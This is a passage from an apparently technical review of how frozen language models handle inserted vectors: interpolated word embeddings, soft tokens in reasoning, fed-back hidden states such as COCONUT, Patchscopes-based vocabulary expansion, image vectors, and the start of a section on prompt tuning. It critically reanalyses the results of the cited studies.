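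They also found voids by moving away from a pseudoword in random directions, measuring the move in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Up to a distance of 0.4, 74.9% of top predictions kept the original sense. The figure fell to 36.3% for distances from 0.6 to 1, and to 14.1% from 1.2 to 1.8. For "The event is in Canada", BERT predicted countries at short distances, but from 0.6 onwards it predicted adjectives such as "annual" and "amateur", which don't fit the sentence.

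Even the 14.1% probably overstates how much of the sense survived. At a distance of 1.8, the vector points almost the opposite way from the pseudoword, yet BERT still completed "It lasted for" with "hours" and "minutes". The word "lasted" is enough to suggest a length of time, whatever vector replaces "for".

They also averaged the separate pseudowords for one sense and tried the average in new sentences. Only 11.1% of top predictions were correct, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary embedding. If the vectors for a sense filled a region without dents or holes, their average would lie inside it, so the low score suggests that the region may have dents or holes. But the individual pseudowords also worked poorly in new sentences, so the score may have another cause.

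Karidi and colleagues anticipate the objection that BERT was never meant to receive such vectors. They reply that people already treat BERT's output vectors as points in a continuous space and use them for many other tasks. But that practice involves BERT's outputs, and its first layer received only token embeddings in training.

### From apples to bananas

Marro and colleagues tested vectors on the lines between pairs of ordinary words, in six models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. In their main example, the line runs from "apples" to "bananas", and a vector from it replaces the star in several prompts. For "Are ★ red?", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed smoothly along the line. When asked whether ★ are a fruit, Llama 3 favoured "yes" at every point. For "The most common colour for ★ is", Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral favoured "green" in the middle of the line,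 and Gemma 2 partly did. Lines from "cats" to "dogs" and from "water" to "juice" gave similar results. Every point between "cats" and "dogs" was classed as an animal, but the answer to whether it meows depended on its position.

The answers about fruit and animals are weak evidence, because "yes" is correct for both words. A model that treated each vector between them as the nearer word would give the same answers.

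Marro and colleagues conclude from the colour result that these models hold the knowledge that there is a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But many apples are green, and so are unripe bananas. The model could therefore be combining what it has learned about the two real fruits, and a short calculation shows how that can make green the most probable answer.

Suppose that the model's final scores also move in a straight line as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, points out that softmax then turns this straight line into a geometric mixture of the probabilities at the ends:

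*p*ₜ(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1−*t*) · *p*₁(*y*)^*t*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of a next token *y* for the two pure words. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Yellow | 2% | 80% | 29% |
| Green | 18% | 18% | 42% |

Green isn't the top answer for either fruit, but it ranks first in the middle because it is an acceptable answer for both. Red ranks lower there because it is a very poor answer for bananas. In a real model, the scores don't change in an exact straight line between the two words, so this doesn't prove what happened in Llama 3. But it shows that a model can answer "green" without representing a new fruit. The Llama 3 result does suggest that information from both words can reach the output at once. Two fruits with no minor colour in common would better test whether the model represents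 a new fruit.

Marro and colleagues also tested 50 pairs of related things with yes-or-no questions, such as whether apples or bananas can be eaten raw. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" somewhere along the line was at least 5 percentage points outside the range between its values at the two ends. They argue that simple interpolation can't explain this, which is true if the probabilities are interpolated but not if the scores are. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 50% at both ends, "no" has 48% at one end and 2% at the other, and a third reply has 2% and 48%. The formula above then gives "yes" a probability of 72% in the middle.

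In the same data, the answer changes smoothly but unevenly along the line. If it changed at a constant rate, its steepest slope, relative to the total change, would be 1. The measured value averaged 6.2 and ranged from 5.0 in Llama 3 to 9.3 in Phi-3, so much of the change tends to happen in a small part of the line.

### Repeating the word, and half-true operators

Marro and colleagues checked whether the middle of the line between "apple" and "banana" coincided with a third word, such as another fruit. They gave the models the instruction "Repeat the word ★", with the middle vector in place of the star. Only tokens related to apples and bananas reached a substantial probability. This rules out an existing third word as the explanation, but it also counts against the idea of a new fruit in the middle, because the models answered with the two original words.

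*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar instruction to generate training data. It averages the embeddings of two training examples, gives the model the result and tells it to copy its input. The resulting text serves as a new training example, so it only has to be useful for training, whether or not the model interpreted the average correctly.

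Marro and colleagues also interpolated between logical operators. When exactly one input is true, AND gives false and OR gives true, so the correct answer must change somewhere between them. They report "fuzzy" operators in between, whose results are best described by a number between 0 and 1. But this number is the probability of an answer, which is not the same as a degree of truth. Because a transformer is continuous, any model that answers correctly at both ends must pass through the intermediate probabilities. The models also often got the ordinary operators wrong, so some of the interpolations started or ended at an unreliable answer.

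The point on the line where an answer changes also has no simple meaning, because an equal mixture of two vectors need not point halfway between them. The longer vector has more influence on the mixture's direction, and direction is most of what remains after normalisation. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens, by mixing the embedding of the mask token equally with an average of the embeddings of the four most likely words. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, and the mixture had turned through 60% of the angle between them instead of 50%. The mixture was also shorter than both vectors at 99.4% of positions.

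### Newer models switch more abruptly

Backour tested mixtures of words in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, both from 2026. In one test, a vector combined half the embedding of a red thing, such as blood, with a quarter each of the embeddings of a green thing and a blue thing, such as grass and sky. A model that kept these proportions when asked for the colour would have given red a probability of 50%. Over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the average probability of red was 99.5%.

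The main experiment used 1,000 questions, each with two words that call for different answers. For example, the model might be given a vector between "lava" and "fridge" and asked whether it is hot or cold. Backour measured where the model's internal vector lay between the vectors that the two pure words produce. The score is 1 if this position always matches the mixing weight, and 0 if it jumps from one end to the other at the halfway point. For comparison, Backour also tested untrained copies, which have the same architecture but random weights.

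| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The architecture alone makes the response somewhat nonlinear, but training makes it much more so, and the response becomes more like a step as models get larger. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way up the stack and 0.33 at the end, so the model does much of its settling on one word in the early layers. Settling on one word seems useful for ordinary text, where every input vector is a word and small deviations from it carry no information.

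These results make it less likely that large current models give most blends a meaning of their own. But the score only measures movement along the line between the two end states, so it would miss an internal vector that moved off that line towards a third meaning. Backour's questions also offered two answers and compared only their probabilities, so the test would have missed an answer like "green".

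### Tokens that last for half a step

In their other main experiment, Marro and colleagues left every embedding unchanged and varied the tokens' "duration", the multiplier on each token's contribution to attention. They picture a sentence as a signal in time, in which each token normally lasts for one step. If token *k* has attention score *s*ₖ and duration *d*ₖ, its weight before normalisation is

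*d*ₖ · exp(*s*ₖ) = exp(*s*ₖ + log *d*ₖ)

So changing the duration is the same as adding log *d* to the score. Halving a token's duration lowers its score by 0.69.

If four "apple" tokens in a list have the same score *s*, their total weight at half duration is 4 × 0.5 × exp(*s*) = 2 × exp(*s*), the same as for two full-duration tokens. If exp(*s*) is 1 and the rest of the text contributes 6, the four half-duration tokens together receive 2/8, or 25%, of the attention, as would two full-duration tokens. Four full-duration tokens would receive 4/10, or 40%. If the four copies also have the same value vectors, the attention head's output is identical for two full-duration tokens and four half-duration ones.

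The copies aren't quite identical, because the model also encodes their positions. But the experiment shrank the spacing between positions too. Each token starts where the previous one ends, so four half tokens take up the same space as two full ones. The shortened list therefore resembles a list of two apples in both weight and position, and it is not surprising that Llama 3 answered "2" at some durations.

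In the 200 counting tasks, the duration ranged from 0.1 to 1, and a number counted as an answer if it was the model's top choice at any point in that range. The models gave 190% more distinct answers than a fixed count would, or 2.9 times as many. Including only numbers up to the true count lowers this to 2.7 times. On that stricter measure, the effect varied widely between models, with a ratio of 3.6 for Llama 3 but only 1.3 for Gemma 1. When whole steps in 200 how-to tutorials were shortened, the models gave about three times as many different step counts as a fixed count would.

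They conclude that these results are incompatible with a discrete interpretation of language models, but the counting results don't establish this. A model that counts by total attention weight could have learned to do so from whole words alone, since attention scores already vary continuously in ordinary text. A discrete view of language also doesn't imply that the answer should stay at 4, because the experiment changes the arithmetic inside every attention head.

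The addition experiment also fits an explanation based on weight and position. The researchers shortened the duration of one of the two numbers in a sum, such as 13 in 24 + 13. In 87% of the usable cases for Llama 2, there was a duration at which the model favoured the first digit of the answer to a sum with a one-digit number, such as 24 + 3. For Llama 3, the figure was 26%. Llama 2's tokenizer has a token for each digit, while Llama 3's treats a two-digit number as one token. Two shortened digit tokens can fit in the space of one, but a single token for "13" contains no separate digits to squeeze together.

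They also changed the duration of every token in a sentence by the same factor, which visibly changed the output. They take this as evidence that duration is an intrinsic property of the models. But a factor shared by all tokens cancels when attention divides by the total weight. If the factor applied to every token, the effect must have come from the stretched or shrunken positions. Changing the weights and positions separately would show how much each contributes to the other results.

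### From an addition instruction to a subtraction instruction

Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on points along a line from the instruction "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." (Modulo 17 means keeping only the remainder after division by 17.) Both instructions are seven tokens long and differ only in the task word, so the line runs between "addition" and "subtraction". After the instruction came 1 to 32 worked examples, all of them additions, and then a new problem. A second line ran from the addition instruction to a set of seven synthetic vectors, which had the same lengths as the original embeddings but didn't form an instruction.

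They tested 21 points on each line, with eight prompts at each of six example counts, for a total of 2,016 measurements. The table shows how much the log-probability of the correct sum changed per unit of distance in embedding space.

| Part of the line | Towards "subtraction" | Towards the synthetic endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Middle half | 20.7 | 6.8 |
| Last quarter | 7.5 | 3.4 |

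On both lines, the model was about 5.6 times as sensitive in the middle as near the addition instruction. Tong and colleagues read this as a smooth neighbourhood around a familiar instruction, followed by a transition to a different interpretation. Part of the difference is geometric, because on a straight line between two equally long vectors at right angles, the direction turns about 1.4 times as fast in the middle half as in the first quarter. Most of the difference therefore comes from the network itself, which agrees with the step-like responses that Backour found.

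The synthetic line is a useful control because the output also became somewhat more stable towards its far end, where there was no instruction. A stable region on such a line is not evidence that the model processes the vectors there as meaningful. The two columns can't be compared directly, because the synthetic line could change all seven vectors and so spread its effect over a longer distance. The experiment covers only one task and one synthetic endpoint, and the averages combine prompts with one example and prompts with 32.

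### How little of the space these lines cover

On a straight line between two word embeddings, the angle from any point to the nearer word is at most half the angle between the two words. Even if the embeddings are at right angles, every point is therefore within a cosine distance of 0.29 of one of the words. In the tests by Karidi and colleagues, even moves in random directions usually preserved a word's sense at distances up to 0.4. We would therefore expect sensible output along the line even if the model merely tolerates some distortion of a familiar word.

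Using related words makes sensible output even more likely. "Apples" and "bananas" are both plural nouns and both fruits, so the sentence is grammatical with either word, and most questions about it have the same answer. Marro and colleagues also chose the 50 pairs for their measurements because the words in each pair had properties in common.

Testing every pair of words would still cover little of the space. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, but its embedding space has 768 dimensions. If its embeddings pointed in independent random directions, the best match for a random vector across all the lines between pairs would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. These experiments don't reach the part of the space that contains the random vectors GPT-J defined as small round objects or members of groups.

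## Vectors supplied by a network: mixtures of tokens, hidden states and images

In the experiments on lines between words, the researchers chose which words to blend and in what proportions. A language model's output can determine both, because at every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and some methods use those probabilities to build the next input vector. Other methods feed back a hidden state, which is the residual stream at one position after a given layer, or take vectors from an image encoder. Researchers can check whether the vectors help, because these methods are applied to tasks with known answers. But many developers also retrain the language model on the new inputs, so researchers need a frozen model to see how a network responds to vectors it never received in training.

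### Averaging the candidates for the next token

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Ordinarily, a program draws one token at each step and discards the other candidates. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, kept three reasoning models frozen and replaced each drawn token with an average of the candidates' embeddings:

*ẽ* = Σ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ

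Here *p*ₖ is the probability of token *k* and *e*ₖ is its embedding. The weighted sum is called a soft token. If the model gives "first" 70% and "next" 30%, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "first" plus 0.3 times the vector for "next". In practice, the method keeps only the most probable tokens (10 or 15 worked best) and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Once the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

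Zhang and colleagues hoped that a soft token would let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. To find the exact probability of an answer, you multiply each possible next token's probability by the probability of the answer given that token, then add the results. They approximate this sum by running the model once on the weighted average of the token vectors, which is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly between tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 60% and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while the other has a probability of 40% and leads to it 10% of the time. The exact sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, but a model that treats the blend as if it were the first token would give 90%. The step-like responses that Backour found in newer models are closer to treating the blend as a single token than to computing the exact sum.

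The reported gains were modest but consistent:

| Model | Maths, ordinary | Maths, soft | Coding, ordinary | Coding, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% | 86.32% | 85.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% | 83.03% | 83.23% | 84.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31% | 82.42% | 83.14% | 83.84% |

Correct solutions to the maths and science problems were also 12% to 22% shorter. However, Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and reported the best ones. About two thirds of QwQ-32B's average gain in maths came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 25 of them with soft tokens and an average of 23 with ordinary sampling.

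Zhang and colleagues warned that soft tokens are out of distribution and that a long run of them can make the model collapse into repetition. Their remedy, Cold Stop, inserts the end-of-reasoning marker when the entropy of the model's predictions stays below a threshold for a set number of steps. The next table shows how much QwQ-32B depended on this rule.

| Input at each reasoning step | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
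|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampled token | 76.88% | 62.00% |
| Soft token, with Cold Stop | 83.33% | 62.72% |
| Soft token, without Cold Stop | 73.33% | 56.98% |
| Equal average of the top five tokens | 6.66% | 7.49% |
| The last layer's hidden state | 0% | 0% |

Without Cold Stop, soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling on both tests. The ordinary baseline had no such stopping rule, so we can't tell whether the gain came from blending tokens or from stopping in time. The equal average almost always failed. Even when the model is nearly certain of the next token, an equal average gives 80% of the weight to four others.

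### Why a frozen model follows the top token

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested soft tokens on three frozen models with 32 billion parameters each. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable token.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
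|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

Plain soft tokens lowered the average for all three. This seems to contradict the earlier gains, but Wu and colleagues used fixed settings and describe no rule like Cold Stop. In their tests, QwQ-32B scored 57.71% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 56.98% that Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop. Soft tokens may therefore have had a similar effect in both studies, with the results differing mainly because of how the reasoning ended.

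Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step, they compared the model's predictions for three inputs: the soft token, its most probable token alone, and its second most probable token alone. The predictions for the soft token were nearly identical to those for the top token, but often differed almost as much as possible from those for the second token.

The weights in the soft tokens explain much of this match. In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats in the weights that QwQ-32B produced, the same as a blend of two tokens at about 95.5% and 4.5%. Replacing a soft token with its top token barely changed the hidden states, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Even where several tokens shared the weight, the choice was often between prepositions or between punctuation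 marks, such as "(" and "{", where the blend reflects doubt about notation and has little to do with exploring two solutions.

For a fairer test with a more balanced blend, Wu and colleagues picked steps at which the top two tokens led to clearly different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They applied the logit lens to every layer and counted how many of the blend's top ten tokens also appeared in the top five for each token alone. The overlap with both tokens rose in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token climbed to 100% while the overlap with the second fell. The network thus seems to represent both continuations briefly before one dominates.

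The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the evidence that the two tokens briefly coexist is weaker than the evidence that one eventually dominates. The test also gave the larger weight to the token that the model already preferred, so the context may have favoured that token regardless of the weights. Giving the second token 0.6 and the first 0.4 would separate the effect of the weights from that of the context, but Wu and colleagues don't describe trying this.

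Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for the origin of this behaviour in Pythia-1B, a frozen model with saved copies from throughout its training. They fed it equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. Its final predictions had low entropy, while those of an untrained copy stayed close to the maximum, and the entropy fell gradually during training. They conclude that training on next-token prediction makes a model commit to one token. But low entropy shows only that the prediction was confident, not that it followed from one of the blended tokens. A default answer could be just as confident. An untrained model also makes nearly uniform predictions for ordinary words, so its high entropy isn't evidence that it preserves blends.

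### How feedback amplifies small differences

Soft thinking feeds the model's predictions back hundreds or thousands of times. Backour showed that this repetition can destroy a mixture even if the transformer handles every blend perfectly, a problem that doesn't arise with a single blend of two nouns.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and that the current input gives A the weight *w*. Let Δ_A be the logarithm of the odds of A over B that the model would give for the next step after pure A, and Δ_B the same quantity after pure B. If the model's scores mix in a straight line, the next weight *w*′ satisfies

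log[*w*′ / (1 − *w*′)] = *w*Δ_A + (1 − *w*)Δ_B

If Δ_A = 4 and Δ_B = −4, each token strongly favours its own continuation, and a starting weight of 55% becomes 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97% over the next five steps. If the values are only 1 and −1, a weight of 70% falls to 60%, 55% and 52%, and a weight of 30% rises to 40%, 45% and 48%. Both blends approach an equal mixture, and the information about which token had the larger weight disappears.

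The boundary lies where (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 equals 2. In the symmetric case, each token then favours its own continuation by e², or about 7.4 to 1. Backour measured this quantity in the frozen models Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 questions, following each for 50 steps. It stayed mostly above 2, so whichever token started slightly ahead soon took over. The model processed only the two pure continuations, and Backour blended their scores afterwards, so the collapse came from the feedback alone. The questions were short and had one-word answers, so long mathematical reasoning may behave differently.

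Raising the temperature of the feedback weakens the preferences, but it can push them below the boundary, where differences fade instead of growing. Backour also proved that, under certain conditions, keeping a mixture of *K* tokens exactly stable requires at least *K* − 1 separate corrections that depend on the context, so no single adjustment to the weights would work for every prompt.

These findings are compatible with the smooth change that Marro and colleagues found between apples and bananas. A blend with 95% of its weight on one word is close to that word, so it can produce nearly the same output even if the output changes smoothly between the two words. The tasks also differ. Both words may support the same answer to a question about a property of fruit, but in a reasoning step the model has to continue the text, and a continuation that fits one candidate may make no sense after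 the other. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the runner-up at one step was "let", but the next prediction was never a word that could follow it.

### Adding noise to soft tokens

Plain soft tokens also remove the randomness of ordinary sampling. With the same prompt and settings, the model produces the same reasoning every time, usually close to what greedy decoding would write. Wu and colleagues restored the randomness with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds a random number *g*ᵢ to the logarithm of each probability *p*ᵢ before computing the weights:

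*y*ᵢ = exp((*g*ᵢ + log *p*ᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((*g*ₖ + log *p*ₖ)/τ)

The number τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose that two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, and τ is 0.5. The weights become 29% and 71%, so the less probable token gets the larger weight. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token the largest component exactly as often as ordinary sampling would draw it. The model receives something like a sampled token with small amounts of others mixed in.

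With this noise, all three models scored slightly better than with ordinary sampling, by 1.05, 0.69 and 0.42 points. Most of the improvement over plain soft tokens only recovers the points lost by removing randomness. For the DeepSeek model, noise raised the average by 7.42 points, of which 6.37 brought it back to the level of ordinary sampling. Blending can therefore account for at most about one point of the gain, and some of that may come from choosing τ based on performance. Another kind of noise, from a Dirichlet distribution, beat ordinary sampling in only one of the three models.

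### Training on soft tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to differ, so methods that train on soft tokens add noise to the soft tokens. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) added the noise directly to the input vector and trained the model on chains of hundreds of soft tokens. The model did best when it trained with soft tokens and then solved new problems with ordinary tokens. Training with soft tokens also changed the model's predictions on unrelated tasks less than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

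Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) objected in *SofT-GRPO* that noise on the vector is hard to trace back to the probabilities. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so many different sets of weights give the same vector, and the vector doesn't determine which token's probability training should raise. They added Gumbel noise to the probabilities instead. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a single attempt was only 0.13 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. The main benefit was thus greater variety between attempts, as with the random vectors that other researchers placed beside a prompt.

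Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, reported larger effects in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each step, they drew several tokens and combined their embeddings. Training this way improved results by 5% to 35% on seven of ten reasoning tasks and reached similar accuracy with half as many attempts. They also found higher entropy in the hidden states, which they suggested could help the model explore. The training changed the weights, so the result doesn't conflict with the collapse in frozen models.

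Work from the second half of 2026 continues in both directions. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason in soft tokens with Gumbel noise and to give only its final answer in ordinary tokens. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) trains a separate component to produce the soft tokens, which reduces the computation needed for each step. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses soft tokens only during fine-tuning on written solutions, blending each correct token's embedding with an average of the model's own candidates. The finished model uses ordinary tokens.

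### Feeding back a hidden state

COCONUT, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the vocabulary and uses the hidden state after the last layer as the next input vector. This vector need not lie among the embeddings, and a frozen model can't use it. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on QwQ-32B without training, the model answered nothing correctly and always ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens.

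They blame a mismatch between the network's final hidden states and its input embeddings. Large models usually have separate input and output tables, so training shapes the final hidden state for scoring the next token, and nothing makes it resemble an input embedding. A soft token avoids the mismatch because it is an average of input embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the output table produces from the hidden state. Smaller models often use one table for both input and output, which gives training an easier starting point.

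COCONUT therefore trains the model, starting with written solutions and replacing their steps with hidden states a few at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated this with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on a test of made-up facts, such as "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a blicket", followed by a question with two possible answers. They then tested the trained models again with the hidden states removed from the input.

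| Model | Written reasoning | COCONUT | COCONUT, hidden states removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

COCONUT clearly outperformed written reasoning in the smaller models, but it performed almost as well without the vectors that were supposed to contain the reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the output table to GPT-2's hidden states at each step. The final answer dominated from the start, whereas in written reasoning the correct intermediate step came first. They conclude that the model learned to find the answer while processing the question and then copy it through the later steps. The hidden states may still contain information about the answer, but the model didn't need it. High accuracy with inserted vectors is therefore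 weak evidence that a model uses them, unless removing them lowers accuracy.

Small models that had never learned ordinary language behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained them from scratch on a simplified version of the test, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. Removing the hidden states lowered the accuracy of a two-layer model from 94.5% to 13.8%. Its hidden states gave most of their probability to the correct next step but kept a substantial share for other reachable steps, as expected if the model was holding several options at once. The shape of the network also mattered. Among models with about 15 million parameters, removing the hidden states lowered the accuracy of a wide two-layer model from 96.0% to 30.9%, but that of a narrow twelve-layer model only from 72.4% to 70.0%.

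### Asking a model to repeat a hidden state

COCONUT's hidden states have no known meaning, so nobody can say whether the model reads them correctly. Hidden states taken from ordinary text are easier to check. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, do so with a frozen model. Patchscopes copies a hidden state from one prompt into another written to make the model put the state's content into words. SelfIE has the model answer questions about the vector as if it were a passage of text. Later methods, such as LatentQA and activation oracles, fine-tune the model that describes the vector, so their success doesn't show what a frozen model would do.

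Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used Patchscopes on words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Llama2-7B receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". They ran the word through the frozen model, saved the hidden state at the last piece, and put it in place of X at the input of a new prompt:

Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)

With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, the hidden state from at least one layer worked. The new prompt contains no hint of the word, and a default answer could hardly match thousands of different words. The model must therefore have used information in the vector, although it had never received such a vector at its first layer. The result is much stronger evidence of this than a plausible definition of a random point.

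Hidden states from the earliest layers rarely worked, even though they also contain the word's last piece. This suggests that the model wasn't just guessing the word from "appiness", which leaves few options. The success rate rose sharply around layers 3 and 4, once the network had had time to combine the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this combination in the same model to layer 1. There, attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward step merges it with the last piece's own vector. The merged vector apparently needs a few more layers before it also works as an input.

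Another of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggests why it works there. They split words that are normally a single token into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the embedding matrix. By layer 15, the nearest row was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. The network had rebuilt a vector similar to the one it would have received for the whole word. When a word has no row of its own, the hidden state may likewise resemble the row it would have had.

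It is less clear that the model treats the vector as a word, because it could instead extract the separate pieces and write them out in order. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the previous tokens from a hidden state (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). In Llama-2-7B, this became harder around layer 10 for the last token of multi-token words and names, as if the model had replaced the pieces with a single unit. The hidden states that worked best for repetition come from slightly earlier layers, where the pieces may still be present. A useful control would be to have the model repeat meaningless strings made from the same pieces. If it repeated them equally well, repetition would not require it to recognise a word.

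### Turning hidden states into new vocabulary

If a hidden state can stand for a whole word, it could become a permanent row of the embedding matrix and save the model from processing several pieces. Kaplan and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They found the earliest layer whose hidden state made the model repeat the word.
2. They moved that hidden state into the space of the embeddings with a linear map, which they had fitted to the model's existing tokens. A second map produced a row for the output table.
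3. They adjusted all the new rows with two correction matrices, one for each table, and trained these briefly while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

For comparison, they trained other new rows the same way but started them from the average of the pieces' embeddings. The table shows how often Llama2-7B predicted the next token correctly.

| Text | Original vocabulary | New rows from averages | New rows from hidden states |
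|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The starting vector made a large difference, especially in Arabic. The new rows reduced the number of tokens in the three collections by 10.5% to 14.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the method also changes the output table, so these scores don't measure only how well the model reads the new inputs. The correction matrices had also already adapted the vectors to the model.

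In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained only the embeddings. The savings could be large, because this model's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English. They found that the network assembles words in stages. Given "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la", it could repeat "Lay" from a hidden state after the first layer and the full name after the fifth. Adding such fragments as well as whole words gave two to three times as many new vocabulary items.

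In several languages with non-Latin scripts, starting from hidden states scored about 20 points higher on later tests than the alternatives. In languages with Latin scripts, simply averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked best. Hidden states did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, because a network can only supply a good vector for a word it has learned to assemble.

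Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, kept the language model frozen and computed new embedding rows without training them. They worked with characters that Llama 3.2 1B encodes as several tokens. For each character, they ran its tokens to a chosen layer, averaged the hidden states, and estimated the single input vector that would have produced that average. The estimate used the model's 128,000 existing tokens, whose embeddings and hidden states they could both compute. One version averaged the embeddings of the tokens with the most similar hidden states, and others used linear regression. In 12 languages, the shortened sentences often produced last-layer hidden states similar to those of the originals, though this doesn't guarantee equally good answers.

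### Images

In 2021, DeepMind's system Frozen showed that a language model could use vectors from an image encoder without any change to the model's weights. The researchers trained the encoder to produce vectors that made the model write the right caption. Merullo and colleagues (2022) froze the image encoder too and trained only a linear map between it and GPT-J. The language model could still describe images, and it did best with an encoder that had been trained on images with captions.

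Gradient descent selected these maps because they worked, but the same map also has to work for photographs outside its training data. If the prompt contains nothing about a new photograph and the caption correctly mentions a dog on a beach, that information must have come from the inserted vectors. This makes captioning better evidence than a soft prompt that an experimenter fits to one fixed output. Churchill and Skiena also mention a 2024 result by Pang and colleagues, in which one frozen layer from a text-only model successfully processed image vectors for several tasks. That result shows that one layer is flexible, but it doesn't show that a complete language model can interpret such vectors.

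Image vectors can work well even when they have much larger norms than word embeddings and change direction more slowly from layer to layer. If *LatentLens* is right that the image encoder has already done the early layers' work, an image vector is more like a hidden state from partway up the network than a row of the embedding matrix, and the frozen Llama2-7B could use hidden states of that kind at its input. The comparison has limits, because many current image models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, also train the language model on images. These models show that a transformer can learn to use image vectors, but only the systems with frozen language models show that it can use them without being trained on them.

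## Vectors found by optimisation: soft prompts

Prompt tuning searches for one fixed set of vectors, called a soft prompt, that makes a frozen language model do a task well on any input, whereas an image encoder computes new vectors for every photograph. The search finds vectors that work, but it is much less clear whether they mean anything that words could express.

### How prompt tuning works

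Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the method in its simplest form. Suppose that the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative:

1. Choose how many vectors to insert and where they start. They can start as random numbers or as copies of word embeddings.
2. Put the vectors in front of the embeddings of a review, run the frozen model, and compute the loss, which is −log(probability of the correct label).
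3. Use backpropagation to find how the loss would change with each number in the inserted vectors. Ordinary training does the same calculation for the model's weights.
4. Move each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leave the weights alone, and repeat with more reviews.

If *P* stands for the inserted vectors, the search looks for the *P* that minimises

ℓ(*P*) = average over the examples of −log p(correct answer | *P*, input)

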